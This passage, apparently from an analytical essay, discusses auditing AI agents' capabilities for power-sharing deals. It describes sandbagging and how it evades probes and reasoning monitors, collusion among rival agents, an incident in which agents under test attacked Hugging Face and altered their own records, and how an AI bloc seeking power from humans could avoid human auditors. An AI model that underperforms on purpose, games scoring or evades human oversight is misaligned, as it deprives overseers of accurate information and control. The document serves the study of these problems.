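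Reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, can catch cheating that doesn't show in a score. If an agent cheats in 4 percent of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts at random has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If it cheats in 1 percent of runs, the chance is 39 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 300 transcripts. These figures assume the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. The work is slow but feasible. For example, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models.

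However, reviewers can read only what the set-up records. The adapted set-up with which GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next in a form ARC Prize cannot see. Members may therefore have to choose between a set-up that lets an agent perform at full strength and one that lets reviewers follow its reasoning.

Even an accurate score is misleading if the member then uses a weaker model, perhaps because the one it tested costs too much to run all day. The auditor can add test tasks to the member's ordinary work without notice and compare the results with the original score. But this interrupts the work, and a member that recognises the tasks can switch to the stronger model until they end. Cryptographic proof that the same model is running would be harder to evade, but it would also have to cover the harness and the computing budget, because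 the same model can get different scores under different setups, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with 70 and 100 percent.

### Why silence can reveal weakness

If these checks make strength impossible to fake, the auditor may not have to force anyone to take the test. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces this reasoning to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. In the models that follow them, an informed party chooses how much of its evidence to show but cannot show anything false.

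Suppose a member's strength is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and the others assume that any member that skips the test has the average strength of those that skip it. If everyone skipped it, each would count as 30, so members with a strength of 40 or 50 do better by taking the test to prove their strength. The average among the rest is then 20, so a member with a strength of 30 takes it too. That leaves 10 and 20, with an average of 15, so a member with a strength of 20 also takes it. Only the weakest has nothing to gain from the test, and the others can infer its strength from the fact that it skipped. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

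Fewer members come forward if proving their strength is burdensome. A test might expose a member's tactics, for example, and hurt it as much as losing 12 units of strength. Members with 40 or 50 would still take the test, but one with 30 would end up with the equivalent of 18, less than the 20 it gets by staying silent. A less burdensome test that reveals little beyond the score would therefore bring more members forward.

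Members must also have no innocent reason to stay silent. If half of all members could not prove their strength, a silent member's expected strength would be about 26, so members with a strength of 10 or 20 could stay silent and be mistaken for members who had no way to prove theirs. The auditor can remove this excuse by offering every member the same test. The other members must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and Ali and colleagues cite research on cases where naive audiences do not.

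Above all, members must want to look strong. They usually do under proportional shares, but they may not if a rival can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Suppose a member has a 70 percent chance of winning a conflict and would lose 10 points by fighting. Once it proves this, the rival will offer it 60 points, which is what it could expect from a fight, so it gains nothing from the proof. Ali and colleagues find that in this kind of bargaining, unravelling can fail when full disclosure never makes a party better off. Outcomes then range from full disclosure to none. An index avoids this problem only if members cannot go back to take-it-or-leave-it offers after seeing the results.

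Motives for hiding strength undermine the argument more directly. A member that is planning a surprise, avoiding heavier duties or afraid of a preventive attack may stay silent because it is strong, so the others can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness. Requiring everyone to take the test would not solve this problem, because an agent can always fail on purpose.

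## Checking for hidden strength

A member that passes a fair test has the capability the test measures. A member that fails may lack the capability, but it may also have failed on purpose or been given a poor prompt. A score therefore sets only a minimum for a member's strength. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls its test results a "lower bound" on what the model might do.

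Models often refuse to answer in some tests of dangerous knowledge, so OpenAI also estimates an upper limit on their ability by counting every refusal as correct. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent under ordinary scoring and 90 percent with refusals counted as correct. The higher figure is an upper limit only if none of Astra's wrong answers were deliberate.

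### Why nobody can prove weakness

The unravelling argument depends on evidence that weaker members cannot copy. If members want to look weak, the weakest needs evidence that stronger members cannot copy. No such evidence exists, because a member with a strength of 50 can score 10 as easily as a member with a strength of 10. Suppose again that strengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are equally likely, but every member now gains more from looking weak than it loses in share. Every member then scores 10, and because the others know why, they treat it as having the average strength of 30, even if its strength really is 10.

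If only some members hide their strength, an auditor can still trust high readings but not low ones. Suppose one member in five scores 10 regardless of its strength, perhaps because it is planning a surprise or fears an attack. Readings of 20 or more then come only from honest members, but the members that score 10 have an average strength of 21. Accepting their readings underestimates the hiders, while raising them all to 21 gives the weakest honest members more than their strength justifies.

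### Looking for signs in the answers

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who fake memory loss. One of their methods is to compare a patient's score on a multiple-choice test with chance. Someone who knows nothing will still guess some answers correctly, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. An auditor can use this method with only a member's answers.

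*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would give 10 percent. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6 percent. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction, but when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4 and 3 percent. They were able to avoid correct answers but did not take "underperform" to mean that. Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake an illness, so scoring above chance does not show that an agent is honest.

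An auditor can also check whether a member's results are consistent with one another. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. If it scores 59 percent on WeirdML but only 25 percent on ARC-AGI, the ARC-AGI result is typical of a model at 140. The mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but honest agents can also perform unevenly, as GPT-5 did on tasks close to its own time horizon.

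Repeating a question in a different form gives a sharper check. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli asked 2,000 questions twice, moving the answers to different letters the second time. When Llama-3-8B was told to underperform, it chose the letter E about half the time in both versions. It scored 72 percent when E was correct and 4 percent when A was, compared with 38 percent overall when it answered honestly. The check is easy to run and again requires only the answers. But the other two models did not show the pattern, nobody knows how often the check would wrongly flag an honest model, and Cacioli expects that more sophisticated models may not show the pattern.

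Asking a model whether it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) does not work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to underperform, wrongly confessed on three of them, and a smaller Llama model did so on six.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a contest between two teams that tested several methods. Most of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to find out which were hiding ability, and on which tests.

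Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a password known only to the red team. To prove that it had hidden ability, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden ability. The red team gave Baobab and Maple odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for signs of hidden ability.

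In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak but also all three honest models, and it declared Cedar the only one fit for use. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted standard, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

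In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks and wrongly stopped suspecting it. The team had now classified two models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each. It had done better in an easier trial round, where it caught one of two hiding models and flagged no honest ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often these methods fail.

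### Noise, activations and further training

Other methods require access to a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Adding a little random noise to the weights normally makes a model worse. But if the model is holding back, the noise may disrupt that behavior and raise its score. An auditor has to run the test many times, with different amounts of noise.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to Cedar and Oak. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9 percent on tasks where the models were hiding ability and 4 percent where they were not. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a model that was hiding ability. Noise had worked much better on models given a simple instruction to underperform, typically doubling their scores.

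Another method is to read a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through it as it works. The blue team trained *probes*, simple classifiers that run on the activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and the team would have done somewhat better in the first phase if it had trusted them. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and they did not work on Oak.

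Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words affect the next one. They used four methods to sort the heads of four models into groups whose activity rose and fell together. They then compared each model's activity when it was told to answer correctly with its activity when it was told to answer wrongly and given an incentive to do so. Connections within the groups were weaker in the second case for every model and method, but the differences were small, at most 1.7 percent of all possible connections. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored some of the hidden performance and lowered scores when the models were told to answer correctly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

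Further training usually recovered much more. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for models instructed to underperform. For the last column, Niyigaba and colleagues trained only small adjustments to the heads they had selected.

| Model | Underperforming | With noise | After light fine-tuning | After adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
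| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

In the auditing game, fine-tuning worked best, and solved examples and other prompts were unreliable. The ranking changed when the underperformance came from training. On two password-locked Mistral models, showing the model five solved examples gave scores of 58 and 51 percent. Fine-tuning the whole model gave only 28 and 18 percent, so a method that detects one form of hiding may miss another.

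In the game, the blue team trained each model on a single correct solution from Claude Opus, a stronger model, and then retested it. The team skipped Yew for lack of time. Cedar recovered all of its hidden performance. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak the same way, its score on the hacking tasks rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13.

Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted standard gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. Most models rose to nearly 100 percent at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example. A large improvement after training may therefore mean that a model was hiding its ability, or only that nobody had brought out its best performance.

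Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An auditor could train a copy of each member in the same way and base the index on the new scores, without accusing anyone. The training would still change the split between honest members. If two members both score 50 and training raises one of them to 60, their split changes from 50–50 to 54.5–45.5. This seems fair if the member could have trained itself just as easily, because capability means what an agent can do at its best with the resources it has. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to train out of sandbagging than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Open-ended work such as research may also have no correct solutions to train on.

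Training can also change what a model believes about the test. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, trained models on invented documents to convince them that nobody was watching. In one exercise, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant with instructions to pursue sales only when it was confident of being unobserved. When a memo said that monitoring was off, the model withheld damaging facts from a customer 11 percent of the time. After it was trained on documents that made the memo credible, it did so 90 percent of the time. An auditor could try to convince a copy of a member that its score will have no consequences, and see whether the score rises. Haroen and colleagues point out that a lack of change would not prove that the model had nothing to hide.

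### Whether models hide ability unprompted

There is strong evidence that models, including recent leading ones, can hide what they can do, although in almost all these experiments somebody had told or trained them to. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. When told to underperform, both lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. If one of two equal members did this under proportional shares, its share would fall from 50 points to 44.8.

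OpenAI also had a second model read Sol's and Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions said to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 percent of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it would probably not reliably catch Astra trying to sandbag covertly.

Astra also needs less written reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, though it may have seen some of them in training. For Sol, the estimate was under 4 minutes. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

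Evidence that models hide ability unprompted is much weaker. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without explicit instruction. Recent checks have mostly found nothing. In a September 2026 system card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, and none reliably concealed a goal of its own when it suspected that someone was watching.

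Weaknesses in the checks make these results less reassuring. A monitor that catches 11 percent of cases has a 31 percent chance of missing ten cases in a row. Models also often detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one exercise Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

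The experiments with models trained to look weak may be more relevant to rival members. A safety tester mainly wants to know whether a model will start sandbagging unprompted, but in a power-sharing deal a member's owner could train it to do so, as the red team did. A member that controls its own training could do the same to itself.

### Deciding whom to penalise

Suppose one member in five hides its strength, and a test catches half of the hiders but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest members. Out of 100 members, the test flags 10 of the 20 hiders and 8 of the 80 honest ones. About 56 percent of the flagged members are hiders (10 out of 18), and so are about 12 percent of the members that pass (10 out of 82).

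The members could fine anyone the test flags. They should keep the fine separate from the index, because raising a flagged member's reading would also give it a larger share. If hiding is worth 5 points and a member loses that gain when caught, a fine of 5 points would still leave hiding half a point better than honesty. A hider would have equal chances of gaining 5 points and losing 5, so it would break even on average, while an honest member would lose half a point on average because of false flags.

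More generally, let G be the gain from hiding, d the chance that the test catches a hider, f the chance that it flags an honest member, and F the fine. Hiding is worth (1 − d)G − dF on average, and honesty is worth −fF. The two are equal when

F = G(1 − d) / (d − f)

In the example this comes to 6.25 points, and any larger fine deters hiding. The table shows how the fine depends on the test when the gain is 5 points and one member in five hides.

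| Test | Chance that a flagged member is guilty | Fine needed, in points | Average cost to an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% | 56% | 6.25 | 0.63 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 30% | 29% | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Two tests like the first, and both must flag the member | 86% | 15.6 | 0.16 |

Honest members lose less with two tests, even though the fine is larger. But the last row depends on the tests' errors being independent, and an honest model with odd habits, like Baobab, might well fail both.

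If the members cannot take back what a hider has gained, the fine has to be G/(d − f), or 12.5 points with the first test. They might not be able to take it back if the hider has already used the time to prepare a surprise attack. A member that expects to win such an attack may not care about the fine.

A fine can't deter hiding if the test flags honest members at least as often as hiders. In each phase of the auditing game, the blue team flagged one of the two hiding models. It flagged all three honest models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. If those were its usual rates, honest members would be fined more often than hiders, which would give members another reason to hide.

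A fine that deters hiding also makes a flag weaker evidence of guilt. If only one member in fifty still hides, just 9 percent of flagged members are guilty. The members have to keep fining those who are flagged, even though most are honest, because hiding will become worthwhile again if they stop.

### Members that do not know their own strength

We have assumed so far that every member knows what it can do, but current models often do not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success at various tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading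 models became more overconfident as they went along.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted they would succeed 77 percent of the time but succeeded only 22 percent. If two members can each complete 22 percent of the tasks, but one sincerely reports 77 percent and the other reports 22, an index based on their reports would give the first member 78 of the 100 points. Agents tended to judge their chances better before starting a task than when reviewing their finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Their estimates were most accurate when the researchers asked them to look for bugs.

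Overconfidence could also make a fair share look too small. Suppose two equal members would each lose 10 points in a conflict. Each should accept anything over 40 points, but a member that thought it had a 77 percent chance of winning would demand at least 67. Nobody has shown that overconfidence about tasks carries over to conflicts. If it does, an audit would give a member useful information about itself. Barkan and colleagues found that some models lowered their estimates after failing at tasks and made much better decisions as a result, but others did not.

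Models are also poor at predicting their own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. A member's sincere promise never to sandbag is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

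Members may also have abilities they are unaware of, as Baobab perhaps did before it saw the solved science problem. A fine cannot deter a member from hiding these. The auditor could waive the fine for any flagged member that lets the auditor train a copy of it and use the higher score. An honest member would gain from this, because the training might raise its share, while a hider would risk exposure. Refusing would then be a sign of hiding, and something like unravelling could work again. But members may also refuse because they do not want to give an auditor a copy of themselves, and while they can give that reason, a refusal would be weak evidence of hiding.

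## Who does the measuring and what they may see

Whether a member will hand over a copy of itself depends on who the auditor is. The members could measure themselves, measure one another, hire an outsider, or run a computer program that all of them have inspected.

Self-measurement is the weakest option. Fey and Ramsay's result implies that unverified claims can support little more than a fixed split of power. Current models also misjudge their own abilities, even when they have no reason to lie.

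### Members judging one another

Rivals that work alongside each other may know a good deal about each other's strength, but each has a reason to understate how strong the others are. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) presents rules that remove this motive. Each rival reports only how the others compare with one another, and its report does not affect its own share. If some division agrees with every report, the rules must choose it.

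With three members, A's share of 100 points is

100 / (1 + C's strength relative to A, according to B + B's strength relative to A, according to C)

The shares of B and C follow the same pattern. Suppose the true strengths are 50, 30 and 20. If B and C report honestly, B says that C is 0.4 times as strong as A, and C says that B is 0.6 times as strong as A, so A gets 100/(1 + 0.6 + 0.4), or 50 points. If C instead claims that A and B are equally strong, A falls to 41.7 points and B rises to 37.5, but C still gets 20.

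Those shares add up to 99.2, leaving 0.8 points unassigned. De Clippel and colleagues prove that this is the only rule for three members that meets their requirements, and that it assigns all 100 points only when the reports are consistent. Serious disagreement leaves far more unassigned. If A says B is ten times as strong as C, B says C is ten times as strong as A, and C says A is ten times as strong as B, each gets 9 points and 73 go unassigned.

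Four or more members can divide all the points by splitting them into equal pots, one owned by each member. A formula like the one above divides each pot among the other members without counting the owner's reports, and the owner takes what is left. The owner therefore cannot increase its leftovers, and its shares of the other pots depend only on what others report. When several members judge the same pair, the rule combines their ratios, for example by taking the geometric mean. If the reports nearly agree, the division comes close to what they imply. Members can skip pairs they know too little about, as long as at least two others can judge each pair.

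The rule fails if members collude. Suppose four members are equally strong, and A and B agree to exaggerate each other's strength relative to C and D, who report honestly. With geometric means, the shares are as follows.

| A and B each rate the other at | A and B each get | C and D each get |
|---|---|---|
| the same as C and D | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 times C and D | 33.2 | 16.8 |
| 10 times C and D | 37.6 | 12.4 |
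| 100 times C and D | 44.9 | 5.1 |

When A exaggerates B's capability, it raises B's share without changing its own. A loses nothing, so each needs only a promise that the other will do the same. Keeping the reports secret would do little to prevent such deals, because neither gains anything by breaking the promise. A member that registers a copy of itself under a false name has an accomplice it can rely on completely.

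Larger groups can protect themselves better. If six equal members use medians instead of geometric means, two colluders gain nothing as long as the other four agree, because one inflated report out of three or four does not move the median. Three colluders out of six would still gain.

Even without collusion, the rule gives members no reason to report accurately. A member that cares only about its own share does equally well with any report, honest or not. But members also care how strong their rivals become, and one that expects to fight a rival someday would prefer that rival to get a smaller share.

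### What an inspector learns besides strength

Peers and outsiders can both judge a member more accurately if they can look inside it, but what they see may also help them attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

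In their model, one side may secretly build up its strength while the other watches. The first side keeps to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides in total, G is how much better success would be than getting caught, k is the cost of the work, and δ is the weight on the next period's gains. Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 10 percent, S is 100 points and k is 5. If G is 300 points, inspectors need at least a 16 percent chance of detecting the work in each period. If G is 600, they need at least a 49 percent chance.

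Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether a side was cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn where bases are and how well they are defended. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep its word. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

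Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to its fear that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow the government. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. But the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

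An index requires more than these treaties did, because an auditor has to find out how strong a member is, not just whether it has broken a limit. Rivals can see large data centres from outside, much as they could see warships. Weights are much harder to inspect safely, because an inspector that copies a member's weights has most of what makes the member capable. It could search the copy for inputs that make the member fail, or rehearse negotiations with it until it learned the lowest offer the member would accept. The members might therefore agree to count each other's hardware openly and test software only in ways that keep the weights hidden.

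### Proving a score without showing the model

A member can begin with a *cryptographic commitment*. It puts its model's weights through a public formula and publishes the resulting string of data. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the member cannot find different weights that match it. If the member commits before the auditor picks the test, it can no longer train the model on the questions.

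The commitment shows only that the weights have stayed the same. To prove a score, the member adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to show that models with private weights reached stated scores on public data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a procedure for language models that works as follows:

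1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept. The member translates the scoring rule and the model's design, which is public, into equations.
2. The member commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the member.
4. The member runs the model on them and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

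For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a single Nvidia A100 chip takes 138 to 206 seconds to compute the commitment and 41 to 59 seconds to produce the proof. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Checking takes less than half a second in every case. Liang and colleagues estimated these times for a complete proof by adding up measurements of the model's main components on artificial data.

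Commitment takes roughly 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day and a half on one chip, which is manageable because the member does it only once per model. Long tasks are a bigger obstacle. The proof times are for texts of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but an agent might process a million tokens in a long programming task. At 131 seconds for every 512 tokens, the proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about three days, and in practice longer, because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text. The proof also wouldn't cover any other programs the agent used.

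For now, the method suits short questions better than the long tasks that best reveal an agent's strength. It could still help catch a member that tests one model and uses another. Earlier systems can prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, and an auditor could demand such proofs for a random sample of the member's daily work.

The method is much less useful against sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose still yields a valid proof of a low score. The auditor would want to train the model and test it again, but proving that the training was done correctly takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes for each training step on an image model with only 10 million parameters.

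### Testing inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can also send a signed statement of which program is running inside, which is called *remote attestation*. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how trusted execution environments work.

For an audit, the members would inspect and agree on the test program. The chip would then confirm that it was running exactly that program. The member being tested would send in its weights and the auditor would send in its secret tasks, both encrypted so that only the sealed program could open them. The program would run the test, release the score and delete everything else. The member would never see the tasks, so the auditor could use them again.

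The auditor could also train the model inside the sealed area and retest it, which would take too much computation with zero-knowledge proofs. Because the member would not have to give anyone a copy of itself to keep, a refusal would look more suspicious. Training on a few solved examples would add little computation, and sealing the area slows the work only slightly. Schlegel and Sun cite measured slowdowns of at most 7 percent on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

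The hardware is already on sale, but it has weaknesses. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by timing memory operations or by tracking which parts of memory a program used. The members also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is a problem if one of them controls it or has broken into its systems. The examples in *Conditional Recall* are negotiations and sales of secrets. A capability audit would be more demanding, because an agent that normally uses thousands of chips and many outside tools would need all of them inside the sealed system to perform at full strength.

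Schlegel and Sun are most interested in agents that can prove they have forgotten something. The buyer of a secret wants to see it before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. The seller could safely show it first to a buyer that was certain to forget it unless it paid. An AI auditor could likewise study a member's weights and plans inside a sealed area, report one number and then be erased. Japan could have used such an auditor in 1904 to show Russia its strength without revealing its war plans. But if a member's number jumps while its hardware stays the same, its rivals still learn that its software has improved.

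None of these tools proves that a member tried its best. The commitment proves that the weights did not change, the zero-knowledge proof shows that those weights produced the score, and the attestation shows that the agreed program ran. Retraining in a sealed area may bring out ability that a model is holding back, but the member can still submit a weaker model and keep its best one elsewhere.

### Revealing strength only to those who cannot exploit it

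Rivals could also be allowed to see everything after they have bound themselves not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war. The second country may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Inspectors from the first country could confirm its strength but would also find the vulnerable spot.

Suppose the second country is strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, and a war would cost each side 5 points, so the second country expects 70 points from a war. If it proves its strength, the first country will offer it 70 points. Suppose also that a surprise attack on the weak point would gain the first country 10 points and cost the second 15, while an attack on the wrong place would cost the first country 20. The first country will not attack on a guess, but it will if inspectors tell it where to strike. A strong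 country that accepts inspection therefore ends up with 55 points and does better to refuse, even if refusing means war.

Now suppose each country acts through a program that the other can read. The second country's program reveals its secrets only if the first country's program is guaranteed to leave the weak point alone and offer 75 points. Both countries gain. The first gets 25 points, rather than the 20 it would expect from a war.

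DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such programs can reach any achievable division that gives each agent at least what it could get if the others joined forces against it and withheld their private information from it. This includes divisions that waste nothing. If every program matches the agreed one, all the agents disclose their private information. If one agent's program differs, the others share their information only with each other and punish that agent.

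Two programs that each wait to see what the other does could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with some small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if that probability is 1 percent, their formula limits the gain to about 2 percent of the highest payoff any member could get.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The agents must be able to make binding commitments, and each must be able to confirm that the code it has read is the code that controls the other agent. They must agree beforehand on how likely each kind of rival is and on which of many acceptable divisions to aim for. Their programs must also be compatible, and those of independently developed agents may not be. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the same difficulty. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves say that no current AI system or human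 institution is transparent enough or able to make the necessary commitments.

For an index, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that members can prove whatever they disclose, because a weak member cannot prove that it is weak. Conditional disclosure can make members willing to accept inspection, but the auditor still has to determine whether a member that scores low is weak or sandbagging.

Reading an agent's code may also reveal secrets it has not yet agreed to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other in full and report only what the programs allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. Trusted execution environments might serve as the box, though they have the weaknesses described above.

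### The auditor's safety and loyalty

An auditor that knows every member's strength is worth bribing or breaking into. In the first example, B gained 6.4 points per period by adding ten false units to its reading. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a lasting error of that size is worth 64 points to B today, and B could offer the auditor most of those points. Using the median reading of three separate auditors would force B to bribe two of them.

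Nobody can bribe a published program, but members can study it for flaws, and agents under test may look for flaws without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they wanted a way to pass anyway.

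The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Much of this effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. Publishing the scoring rules might have prevented that effort, but the agents would also have learned that an easier way of cheating would work. An auditor therefore needs to keep its scoring program and records on machines the tested agents cannot reach, and to make sure every task has a solution.

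METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the same tendency more widely, with agents facing hard tasks routinely deceiving people or overstepping their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. A test that sets shares of power would give agents another reason to interfere with the scoring.

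The investigation also shows how an outside auditor can come to depend on the party it examines. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what period they could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected choices in drafting and editing.

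One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for a neutral investigator with full access and editorial independence. METR itself wants independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Members of a power-sharing deal could write the auditor's access into the deal and pay the auditor from the joint gains. No member could then cut off that access or pay after a bad result without breaking the deal.

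### Whether humans could be the auditor

Human institutions such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have some of the right experience, since they already test models from competing companies. Neither would be claiming a share of power as a member. Governments could also inspect data centres and punish members that lied.

But human auditors would struggle with the volume of work. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to review more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. If the auditor's AI assistants were copies of one member, or models closely related to it, the other members would have good reason to doubt their impartiality.

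Members would also have to accept that humans would know how strong they were. Agents that shared power openly and under human supervision might not mind, and their human overseers would probably insist on it. A bloc that had formed to take power from humans would be in a position like Iraq's, since its inspectors would belong to the side that wanted to stop it. Humans could use each measurement to judge how dangerous the bloc had become and how soon they had to act.

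Such a bloc would prefer sealed hardware and conditional disclosure, which need no human auditor. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) suggests that trusted hardware and cryptography may help agents keep commitments, but also warns that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others. Better tools for verifying strength would therefore make it easier for AI agents to share power peacefully, whether or not humans would want the deal. The bloc would still need chips it could trust. As long as humans make and run the hardware, they could refuse to supply it or look for ways to read what it conceals.

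## Allowing for improvement that only the member can see

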